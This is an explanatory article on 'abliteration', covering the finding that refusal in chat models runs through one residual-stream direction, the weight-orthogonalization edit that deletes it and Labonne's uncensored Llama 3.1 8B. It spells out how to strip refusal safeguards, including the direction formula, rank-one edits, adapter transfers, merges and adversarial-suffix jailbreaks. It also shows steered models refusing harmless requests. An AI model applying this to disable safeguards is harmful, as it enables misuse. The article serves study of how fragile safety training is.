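# Maxime Labonne's abliterated Llama 3.1 8B: removing refusals by editing a model's weights

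## The finding behind the edit: one direction controls refusal

Abliteration is the open-model community's name for removing a chat model's refusals by editing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, without retraining it. In July 2024, the machine-learning researcher Maxime Labonne abliterated Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model Meta had just released, and posted the edited copy for anyone to download. The method grew out of a discovery that a small group of researchers made that spring. In all 13 chat models they tested, a single direction in the model's internal activity controlled whether it refused a request.

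### Open-weight models and refusal training

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. Anthropic and some other developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let users send in requests. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning that Meta publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and change the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

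After training on a vast amount of text, a model can continue almost any passage, including a dangerous one. Developers then turn it into a chat model through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on example conversations. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the common method, in which developers train the model on unsafe prompts paired with refusals or safe replies. This can block more than 95% of unsafe prompts on standard tests, but it also produces false refusals, where the model declines a harmless request.

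Meta's engineers track both kinds of error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a red team, people who attack a model on purpose to find its weak points, and Meta used their findings in its safety training data. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers. On English requests, it cut violations of Meta's safety policies by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. But a separate filter only works if the user runs it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so if it holds, every copy of the model keeps the safeguard.

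Researchers knew before 2024 that further fine-tuning could undo safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to bring the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model down to about 1% on two benchmarks, with its general abilities intact. As of 2026, enough fine-tuning on enough data can still undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. But removing refusal this way does not reveal where in the model it was.

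### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a useful way to picture this. Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something, and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no computing of its own. Layers communicate through it, because what one layer adds stays there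 for later layers to read unless another layer cancels it.

In a large model the vector can have thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow from the origin, and we can measure how far any vector reaches along it. By 2023, several groups had found that concepts often correspond to directions. For sentiment, a standard example, the further the vector reaches along one particular arrow, the more positive the text is. Nobody had shown that refusal also corresponds to a direction and that deleting that direction switches refusal off.

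### One direction, tested both ways

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso first looked for a refusal circuit, the specific components inside the network that produce refusals, but the rough outline they found taught them little. They then hypothesized that many different harmful requests all lead to one intermediate signal, and that the model refuses whenever that signal is present. They and their colleagues presented the idea on April 27, 2024, in a forum post titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, as part of a training program for safety researchers under Neel Nanda's supervision. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the full paper, followed on June 17. It covered 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2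 and Llama 3.

Finding the direction takes no training. The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at the end of each request, just before the model would begin its reply. They averaged the vectors in each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean over harmful requests) − (mean over harmless requests)

The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, and leaves the average difference between them. Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, an arrow of length one. The subtraction yields a different candidate at each layer, so the researchers tried the candidates on separate requests and kept the best one for each model as its refusal direction.

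A difference between two averages might be only a by-product, just as thermometer readings differ between summer and winter without causing the seasons. That is why the test has two parts. If the direction controls whether the model refuses, erasing it should stop refusals, and adding it while the model processes a harmless request should cause one.

To erase it, the researchers replaced every vector x in the residual stream with

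x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The product r̂ᵀx is a number that measures how far x extends along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along the refusal direction, which the formula subtracts from x. For example, in two dimensions, suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10). Then r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, the part along r̂ is 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8), and x' = (−1.6, 1.2). Nothing along r̂ remains, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. In a real model, the subtraction removes one dimension out of thousands. The researchers applied it at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could add the component back.

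They tested this on 100 harmful requests, on subjects from fraud and malware to physical harm, and scored the replies in two ways. One score counted stock refusal phrases, and the other used a classifier to judge whether the reply was harmful. The second score matters because a broken model that produces only gibberish would also stop refusing. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply across the 13 models, and the models gave harmful answers instead.

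In the reverse test, the researchers added r to the residual stream while the models processed harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. In an example from the forum post, it refused to list five books on machine learning because doing so would be unethical. These replies are good evidence that r is involved in refusal. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from refusing, but it is much harder to see how adding an irrelevant direction would make it refuse in fluent sentences and give a made-up moral reason.

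This second half was less original. Andy Zou and colleagues had shown in 2023 that adding a harmfulness direction to another model raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. After an argument about credit in the comments, Arditi's group added a discussion of earlier work to the post. Erasing the direction was the new part. Nina Rimsky, a co-author of the paper, had previously tried to steer a model away from refusal along a direction, which changed its answers to multiple-choice questions but didn't get it to comply in open-ended conversation. Arditi suggested that erasing works better because the residual stream has almost no component along the refusal direction on harmless requests, so setting the component to zero makes a harmful request look like a harmless one on this one measure. A push of fixed size can easily fall short of that point or overshoot it.

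Further evidence came from jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged. An adversarial suffix is a string of odd-looking text that an attacker adds after a harmful request to get past the model's refusals. Arditi's group measured the component along the refusal direction while a model processed such a prompt. The component was as strong as usual over the words of the request, because the model reads from left to right and had not yet reached the suffix. It was much weaker after the suffix, and weaker than after a random string of the same length. So the attack, which others had found by blind search, seems to work by suppressing the same signal, at least in the one model the group analyzed.

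### Making the removal permanent

Erasing the direction as described so far means interfering with the model each time it runs. Arditi then saw that the same change could go into the weights. The last thing a layer does before writing to the residual stream is to multiply some internal vector t by a matrix of weights W, so its contribution is Wt. Erasing the refusal direction from this contribution gives

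Wt − r̂(r̂ᵀWt) = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

The matrix in brackets on the right does not depend on t, or on anything else about the request. One can compute it once and store it in place of W:

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This is called weight orthogonalization because every column of the new matrix is at a right angle to r̂. The matrix's output therefore has no component along the refusal direction for any input.

The toy example works here too. Suppose W has the columns (1, 4) and (3, 2), and t = (2, 1). Then Wt = 2 × (1, 4) + 1 × (3, 2) = (5, 10), the same x as before. Erasing r̂ from each column gives (−1.28, 0.96) and (0.96, −0.72). The new matrix times t is 2 × (−1.28, 0.96) + (0.96, −0.72) = (−1.6, 1.2), the same result as the first method, which corrected the vector after the multiplication.

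The residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer. If no term in that sum has a component along r̂, the sum has none either. To remove the direction from the whole network, it is therefore enough to edit the table of starting vectors, the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts, and any constant terms those parts add. Arditi and colleagues give the proof in an appendix. The two procedures yield the same model, apart from rounding, but they differ greatly in practice because editing the weights produces an ordinary model file. The file has the same size and speed as the original, runs in the same software, and can be used without knowing anything about directions.

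### How well it worked in 2024

To compare the edit with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers harmfully. The rate was 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama 2 7B, it depended on the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The rate was 22.6% with Llama 2's standard system prompt, which tells the model at some length to avoid harmful content, and 79.9% without it.

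The edit most likely removed the trained habit of refusing but left the ability to follow instructions, including an instruction to refuse. This is interesting to anyone studying how models work, but it offers very little protection. The person who runs an open-weight model also writes its system prompt, and someone who wants harmful answers will leave the warning out, so 79.9% is the relevant figure for judging misuse.

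The edit did little damage elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, it fell from 61.8 to 59.5. Scores on TruthfulQA fell across the edited models. Arditi and colleagues suspected this was because many of the questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what a chat model learns to decline. If so, a model may use some of the same mechanisms to refuse a request and to reject a false premise, and removing one would also affect the other.

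The edit cost under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with the $200 budget of Lermen and colleagues the year before. Anyone with a serious purpose could easily afford either, and Nanda, replying to a skeptic under the forum post, did not claim that the edit did anything fine-tuning could not. But the edit required no training run, so nobody had to collect examples of harmful answers for the model to imitate or get the settings of a fine-tuning job right.

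### What the authors left open

The phrase "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the direction. Arditi and colleagues said explicitly that they did not know what it represents. It might stand for harm, danger, or something people have no word for. They also found the direction in base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned for chat. That fits a guess Arditi had voiced in the spring, that a model learns from ordinary text to tell harmful matter from harmless, and refusal training then ties a new behavior to that existing distinction. The guess would help explain why refusal is so easy to remove, but the paper does not establish it.

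The authors also could not say how a model computes the direction from the words of a request, or how the signal becomes the text of a refusal. They thought that a better method than subtracting averages might find a cleaner direction. They had tested open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned with the methods of the day, so they did not claim that their findings would hold for larger models or different training. That caution was sensible, because later experiments found that refusal involves more than one direction.

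Arditi and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, but programmers had started using the method long before then, helped by an explanatory article that Labonne published in June. The 13 models in the study included Llama 3 8B but not its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta did not release it until July. Nobody yet knew whether the same edit would work on the newer model.

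## Labonne's article and the July 2024 release

Maxime Labonne is head of post-training at Liquid AI, which builds small language models for phones and other devices, according to AI Engineer's *Maxime Labonne*, a 2026 conference biography. Post-training includes refusal training. Labonne earned a doctorate on detecting network intrusions and did research at Airbus and JPMorgan Chase. He also created a free online course on language models and co-wrote a handbook on engineering them. He did not invent abliteration or its name, but his teaching brought the method to a wide audience.

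### From a forum post to a tutorial

The name "abliteration" came from FailSpy, a pseudonymous programmer who took up the method soon after Arditi's group described it in April 2024. Vauban's *Glossary*, which accompanies a tutorial series on the method, derives the word from "obliteration" and "ablation", which is researchers' term for removing one piece of a network to see what it did. FailSpy did not use the name for every edited model, and called a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 "Kappa-3". FailSpy had reached version 3.5 of an abliterated Llama 3 70B by May 28, the date on the hosting company Featherless' page *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5* (2024).

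FailSpy was open about how little testing these models had received. Models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, usually come with a page of notes called a model card. In the *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy credited the forum post and urged people to read it. FailSpy also warned that the model might still refuse or lecture and that the method was too new for anyone to know its side effects, and asked users to report any quirks.

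Arditi's group had released a notebook, a document that mixes code with explanation. FailSpy built another notebook on it, and Labonne adapted and simplified FailSpy's version. He published the result on Hugging Face on June 13, 2024, in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). Arditi's full paper appeared four days later, so Labonne's article explained the group's forum post instead. Readers could follow the article to edit a model without having read any of the research.

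Labonne opened by calling Meta's Llama 3 chat models "heavily censored". He wrote that refusals are crucial for preventing misuse but limit a model's flexibility and responsiveness. He did not weigh one against the other. In one sentence of the conclusion, he acknowledged that abliteration shows that safety fine-tuning is fragile and raises ethical considerations, which he did not specify. That fragility was the article's most important point for anyone relying on refusal training.

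He also argued that abliteration is a general way to change a model's behavior, a form of fine-tuning without retraining. His example was MopeyMule, a model FailSpy had edited to talk in a melancholy style. If Labonne was right, other trained traits may be as easy to edit as refusal. One example is weak evidence for that, although researchers had already used directions to steer other traits.

Labonne's title described a method for any language model, but the article demonstrated it on only one. He judged the edit by reading the model's answers to a handful of harmful requests, and chose a version that answered all of them. This check is reasonable for a tutorial, but it does not give a refusal rate, which Arditi's group had measured.

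### Daredevil-8B

Labonne demonstrated abliteration on Daredevil-8B, a merge he had made by combining the weights of existing models without training. At the time, it had the highest MMLU score of any model its size on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 11,000 uncensored models, uses the abliterated copy as its prominent example of the technique.

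Labonne found that the edit lowered the model's score on every benchmark he ran, and he wrote that it had degraded the model's quality. The damage was minor. Oxte-Pech1's copy of the *Daredevil-8B-abliterated* card gives results from the Nous suite, a collection of four groups of tests, on which the average fell from 55.87 to 55.06. TruthfulQA, the misconceptions test, dropped the most, from 59.05 to 57.47, while the GPT4All group fell only from 73.52 to 73.33. The edited copy still scored well above Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct, which averaged 51.34.

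He then tried to repair the loss with more training. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers would probably break the model, so he chose a lighter method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. The run took 6 hours and 45 minutes on six graphics processors. The resulting model, NeuralDaredevil-8B, recovered most of the lost performance, except on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems. Labonne suggested that the training data needed more math.

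It is hard to tell how much of this was repair. DPO on good data can improve an undamaged model, and Labonne did not report giving the unedited Daredevil-8B the same training. In the Nous results, an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct that had also gone through preference training averaged 52.26, higher than Meta's unedited model. If training can lift an edited model above the original, a recovered score does not mean that it restored what the edit removed.

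Labonne recommended NeuralDaredevil-8B as an improved version of Llama 3 8B Instruct for people who "don't need censorship". On the model card for Daredevil-8B-abliterated, he suggested using it for anything that does not require alignment, such as role-playing.

### The Llama 3.1 8B release

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024. Featherless' *mlabonne/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) dates Labonne's edited copy of the 8B chat model to July 24. Meta had spent months on the safety training that the edit was meant to undo. Labonne could work this quickly because the method needs no training run and he had already applied it to a model of the same size and family.

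The model card is very short. The text in LaniakeaPH's copy, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, describes the model as an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and links to the article. It includes thanks to FailSpy "for the original code and technique" and to two other people for making quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on ordinary hardware. It has no advice on what the model is for, no warning about quirks like FailSpy's, and no test of refusals or harmful answers, so readers could not tell from it whether the edit had worked.

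The Llama 3.1 card also omits Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their colleagues, whom Labonne had thanked by name on the Daredevil card, and credits the technique only to FailSpy. Others repeated this attribution. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024), the page for another edited model, credits FailSpy with developing abliteration. A user who started from these pages would have to follow the link to Labonne's article to learn that the method came from safety research.

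The only measurements on the model card are scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The file history of Labonne's repository, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, shows that an automated account added them about a month after the first upload. The model's average score was 23.13. It scored 73.29 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required length or format; 27.81 on MMLU-PRO, a harder version of MMLU; 6.42 on competition math; and 0.89 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

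The leaderboard rescaled its multiple-choice tests so that random guessing earned zero, which makes these numbers look worse than they are. MMLU-PRO questions have up to ten options, so guessing gets about 10% right, and a score of 27.81 corresponds to about 35% correct. The 0.89 on GPQA is barely better than chance. The card has no scores for Meta's original model, so readers can't tell from it which weaknesses came from the edit.

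In September 2024 huihui-ai, a prolific publisher of abliterated models, posted a model with the same name as Labonne's, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, and almost the same introduction on its card. The card also has a table comparing the edited model with Meta's original. IFEval fell from 80.0 to 78.98 and MMLU-PRO from 36.34 to 35.91, while GPQA rose from 33.55 to 33.93. The table suggests that this kind of edit does little harm to Llama 3.1 8B's benchmark scores, but it may not describe Labonne's file, because nothing on the card identifies the weights as his.

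The same caution applies to tests of refusal. The most direct is *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), which tested both the 8B and 70B models as agents that could use software tools to carry out tasks. In plain chat, Meta's original models refused all 28 harmful requests. After the edit, each agent refused or failed only 2 of 28 harmful tasks. However, some of this compliance existed before the edit, because safety training had carried over poorly from chat to agent tasks. The unedited 70B agent refused only 7 of the tasks and completed 18.

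Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested an edited Llama 3.1 8B in ordinary conversation and counted 24 refusals in 100 harmful requests. That count is probably too high, because Young treated any reply with a stock phrase such as "illegal" or "sorry" as a refusal, even if it gave a disclaimer and then answered. When Young checked 900 replies from a wider set of tests with a trained classifier, the share that were not refusals rose from 72.2% to 95.7%. So the edit does work on Llama 3.1 8B, at least when other people apply it. These studies did not measure how often Labonne's own copy still refuses or how harmful its answers are.

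### Side effects

TruthfulQA scores fell across the models that Arditi's group edited, but models that the community edited do not all follow that pattern:

| Original model | Publisher of the edited copy | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Arditi's group | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| Daredevil-8B | Labonne | 59.05 | 57.47 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | FailSpy | 51.65 | 52.44 |
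| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | huihui-ai | 52.98 | 55.42 |

The testers used different setups, so scores can be compared only within each row. Two scores fell and two rose. These results do not show that removing refusals generally makes a model less truthful, though it may well affect how the model handles misconceptions.

Abliteration mostly preserves general knowledge, though some models lose more than others, and the Llama family Labonne chose tolerates it well. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) compares four models with abliterated versions of them. On MMLU, Llama's score fell from 68.3 to 68.1, DeepSeek's did not change, Gemma's fell by about one point, and Qwen2.5's fell by 3.6. On a shortened version of GSM8K, Qwen2.5's score fell from 83.7 to 74.5, while Llama's hardly changed.

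Math was also the weak point in Young's study, which compared four abliteration tools. Young had complete before-and-after scores for three models and three of the tools. The average loss on MMLU was under one point for each tool. GSM8K scores changed more, and both the largest loss and the largest gain came from Yi-1.5-9B, which solved 70.89% of the problems before the edit. One tool lowered its score by 18.81 points to 52.08%, a drop far too large to be chance. Another raised it by 1.51 points to 72.40%, which could be chance.

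Young suggested that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. If the overlap were unavoidable, every tool that removed Yi's refusals should have hurt its math, but two of the three did almost no harm. A clumsy edit that changed more than necessary would explain the third tool's damage equally well. Young did not report refusal rates for the two gentler tools, so they may have preserved the model's math by leaving more refusals in place. Settling this would require comparing the tools at the same refusal rate, which Young recommended for future work.

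These tests measure what a model can do, but a model could keep the same scores and still behave differently when making a judgment. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task with nothing to refuse. The study used two original models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, and an abliterated copy of each. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks. Fafuła used 60 companies over 18 weeks and asked each model for every prediction five times, which produced 21,600 decisions in total.

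The original models never refused, so the edit had no withheld opinion to reveal. Yet the edited models predicted a rise more often on the same evidence, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. The market's rise over the period cannot explain the gap, because both models in each pair were forecasting the same market and the gap also appeared in weeks when prices fell. Predicting a rise more often did not improve the edited models' investment performance.

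Each model also had to write a sentence against its own decision. The edited models wrote longer sentences and used words of doubt, such as "risk" or "uncertainty", less often. For Qwen, the rate fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words. Fafuła settled on the list of words only after the run, so this result is more tentative. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 for Qwen and fell by 0.008 for Gemma. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%.

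The optimism result is convincing as a description of these two edited models, but it is less certain that removing the refusal direction caused it. Both models came from huihui-ai, whose procedure is not fully public, so some other change to the weights could be responsible. Edited copies can also differ from the originals in files other than the weights. Fafuła had to discard a first run of the edited Gemma because its outdated formatting file had garbled the instructions. The experiment used only one task, in Polish, and Fafuła noted that the shift might reflect a more general positivity that has little to do with finance. Fafuła suggested repeating the experiment with models from a second editor, such as Labonne.

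## Reuse in adapters, merges and compressed copies

Within weeks of Labonne's release, he and others were copying abliteration edits into models that nobody had abliterated directly. This was possible because weight orthogonalization changes each matrix in a very simple way, so the edits fit in a small file.

### Why the edit is portable

Orthogonalization replaces a matrix W with W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, so the difference between the two is

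W' − W = −r̂(r̂ᵀW)

The right-hand side multiplies one column, r̂, by one row, r̂ᵀW. The resulting matrix has rank one, and Arditi and colleagues call their method a "rank-one weight edit". In the earlier toy example, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and W has the columns (1, 4) and (3, 2), so r̂ᵀW is (3.8, 3.4). Subtracting 3.8r̂ from the first column and 3.4r̂ from the second gives the edited matrix. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the edit changes almost 16.8 million numbers, but the whole change is the product of one column and one row, which together contain 8,192 numbers.

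A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a file containing a few column-and-row pairs for each matrix, which software can add to a model's weights. Developers usually create an adapter by training, but they can also subtract an original model's weights from a modified model's and keep the pairs that account for most of the difference. An abliterated model needs only one pair per matrix in theory, but the adapter reflects whatever the publisher changed, and publishers do not all make the same edit. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined Labonne's Llama 3.1 8B and another publisher's Gemma 2 9B, and found that different procedures had produced them, although both are labeled "abliterated".

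Adding the adapter to a second model is less exact. If the second model's matrix is V, the result is V − r̂r̂ᵀW, which writes r̂ᵀV − r̂ᵀW along r̂ instead of zero. The adapter therefore removes the component completely only if both models write the same amount along r̂. Suppose V has the columns (1.1, 4) and (3, 2.1), close to those of W. Then r̂ᵀV is (3.86, 3.48), and the adapter leaves (0.06, 0.08), about 2% of it. If V were very different from W, much more would remain. The second model must also use roughly the same direction for refusal, or the adapter removes the wrong component.

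### From Llama 3 to Hermes 3

On July 25, 2024, the day after Labonne's release, a Hugging Face user called grimjim took an adapter from FailSpy's abliterated Llama 3 8B and added it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abliterated via adapter* (2024). On the model card, grimjim wrote that the result "appears to work" even though the adapter came from the older model, and inferred that the two models have "significant feature commonality".

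Labonne adopted the recipe, called it "lorablation", and first used it on Llama 3.1 70B, with an adapter from FailSpy's abliterated Llama 3 70B. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated* (2024) dates the result to August 3. The model card, which survives in mav23's copy of *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated*, describes the model as fully uncensored in Labonne's own tests, but notes that a more rigorous evaluation would be needed to measure the effect on benchmarks.

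Labonne reused his abliterated 8B model to modify Hermes 3 8B, a chat model that the company Nous Research had built on Llama 3.1. He extracted the difference between the abliterated model and Meta's original as an adapter, then added it to Hermes 3 8B. Featherless' *Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B lorablated* (2024) gives the date as August 16. As evidence, Labonne's card for *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B-lorablated* gives one example, in which Hermes 3 refuses a question that he considered legitimate and the new model answers it.

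Labonne posted a 70B version of the Hermes 3 model the same day. It needed a different adapter, because an adapter's dimensions have to match those of the model's matrices. His card for *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B-lorablated* describes that adapter as the difference between an original Llama 3 and an abliterated Llama 3.1, whereas the card from two weeks earlier names an abliterated Llama 3. The "3.1" is probably a slip. If it is correct, the adapter also contains whatever Meta changed between the two versions.

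The user nbeerbower added one of Labonne's adapters to Nemotron 70B, Nvidia's version of Llama 3.1, according to Featherless' *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-lorablated-70B*. To make *llama-3.1-8b-abliterated-lora*, the user reissbaker had Labonne's 8B model answer a set of harmful requests, then used an ordinary fine-tuning attack, training an adapter for Meta's original model on those answers.

If these transfers worked as well as their makers thought, related models probably share much of the mechanism behind refusal. That would fit the finding that the refusal direction already exists in base models, since chat models built on the same base could inherit it. But the evidence comes from model cards, not controlled tests. The cards don't include refusal rates from before and after the transfer, so readers cannot tell how often Hermes 3 refused in the first place. A proper test would also try an adapter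 of the same size that points in a random direction, to check whether any disturbance to the weights that large would stop the models from refusing.

### Merges

People also merged Labonne's whole model with others. netcat420's *MFANN-llama3.1-abliterated-v2* combines it with one of netcat420's own models using spherical linear interpolation (SLERP). This method blends two sets of weights along an arc rather than a straight line, so that their overall magnitude does not shrink. Four other merges used the resulting model.

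The user gaverfraxz merged Labonne's model with Meta's original. Featherless' *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-HalfAbliterated-TIES* (2024) dates the merged model to September 19. The method, TIES, starts from each model's differences from a common base, drops the smallest ones, resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, and averages the changes that agree. A plain average of the two models would give W − ½r̂r̂ᵀW, which writes half as much along the refusal direction as the original does. But TIES does not compute a plain average, and nobody reported how often the merged model refuses, so the "half" in its name may be inaccurate. The merged model scored 45.51 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, against 73.29 for Labonne's model, but scored slightly higher on MMLU-PRO, at 29.76 against 27.81. The merge may have damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, or the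 leaderboard may have tested the two models differently.

Lin and colleagues provide better evidence on merges. They put 55 harmful requests to a sample of uncensored models and their parents, and counted a request as answered if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. One merge, Konstanta-7B, answered 58.18% of the requests, while its parents answered 85.45% and 47.27%. In this case merging reduced the more compliant parent's tendency to answer but did not remove it. The 12 abliterated models in the sample, which came from various publishers, answered 68.03% on average, compared with 12.51% for the models they were made from.

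### Compressed copies and usage figures

The eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 gigabytes at full precision. Labonne also posted quantized (compressed) copies, and the smallest file in his *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated-GGUF* is 3.18 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Quantization barely affects whether a model refuses. In tests by Lin and colleagues, 12 compressed models answered 68.11% of the harmful requests, compared with 71.90% for the uncensored models they came from.

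Copies soon appeared under other names. The conversion service TensorBlock posted its own version of Labonne's 8B model, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated-GGUF*, which showed 335 downloads in one month in late 2024. On Ollama, a site and program for running models at home, the user vanilj posted *llama-3.1-70b-instruct-lorablated-iq2_xs*, a compressed copy of Labonne's 70B Llama made from another user's compressed copy. It had 564 downloads. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abliterated via adapter* (2026) shows that someone uploaded grimjim's model again under a new account in April 2026.

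By January 2025, 143 people had liked Labonne's repository for the 8B release. As of April 2026, his lorablated Hermes 3 8B had 1,760 downloads in a month, and Hugging Face listed 31 merges, 11 quantized versions and two fine-tuned models made from it. The adapter that started the practice, grimjim's *Llama-3-Instruct-abliteration-LoRA-8B*, had 48 merges in May 2026, but it was made from FailSpy's model, not Labonne's.

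These numbers are modest, and they are a poor measure of use because one download can serve many people or none, and downloads of a copy do not count toward the original. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 news article, explains that open-weight models run on people's own computers without an internet connection, so the developers cannot monitor what anyone does with them.

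### Two censuses of uncensored models

Two research groups have tried to count uncensored models like Labonne's. Lin and colleagues published their count in August 2025. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and drew a graph linking each model to its parent models and training data. They then trained a classifier on 2,436 labeled models to label the rest from their descriptions and their links in the graph. The links let them label a model even if its card was uninformative, for example when it had been trained on a dataset of harmful text. The classifier identified 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these and judged them all to be uncensored.

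The total does not measure how many models have had their safeguards removed, because it includes models that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with almost 20 million downloads. About three quarters of the total, or 8,647 models, are compressed copies. Only 548 models were direct products of abliteration. Of these, 180 had cards that listed the script used. These cards listed only six different scripts, including one from Labonne's online course. This is some evidence that his teaching spread the method, although most cards listed no script.

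10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, along with copies and merges of them. The company searched Hugging Face for models posted between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates. It found 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. That is an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but the 192 originals from huihui-ai led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

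GPT-5 sorted each candidate once, no human checked a sample, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the labels were wrong. The search also missed private collections and other hosting sites. The figures give a useful rough picture of the supply but are less reliable as exact counts.

10a Labs argues that compressed copies matter most because application developers can easily use them. However, when Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), the most downloaded models were the 16-bit and full-precision ones, even though more than half of the repositories used a compressed format designed for home computers.

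The supply grew faster after November 2025, when an automated removal tool called Heretic came into use. Producers had posted about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they posted about 338 a month over the next four and a half. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Heretic and writes that the work had previously required knowledge of a model's internals. Labonne's article had already made the work easier for anyone able to run a notebook, but Heretic reduced it to a single command.

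Heretic explains only part of the increase. It accounted for a little over half of new originals, but other methods produced roughly 150 a month, well above the old average. Production was probably rising anyway, and the old average understates its level by the fall of 2025 because it includes months as far back as early 2024. New GitHub projects built on uncensored models began to increase in mid-2025, months before Heretic, as Ollama made such models easier to install.

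10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two people review 229 GitHub applications and classed only 14, about 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling. They thought most of the other applications had benign purposes. The two groups searched at different times and in different ways, but a gap this large suggests that the 25% depends heavily on the definition and the classifier.

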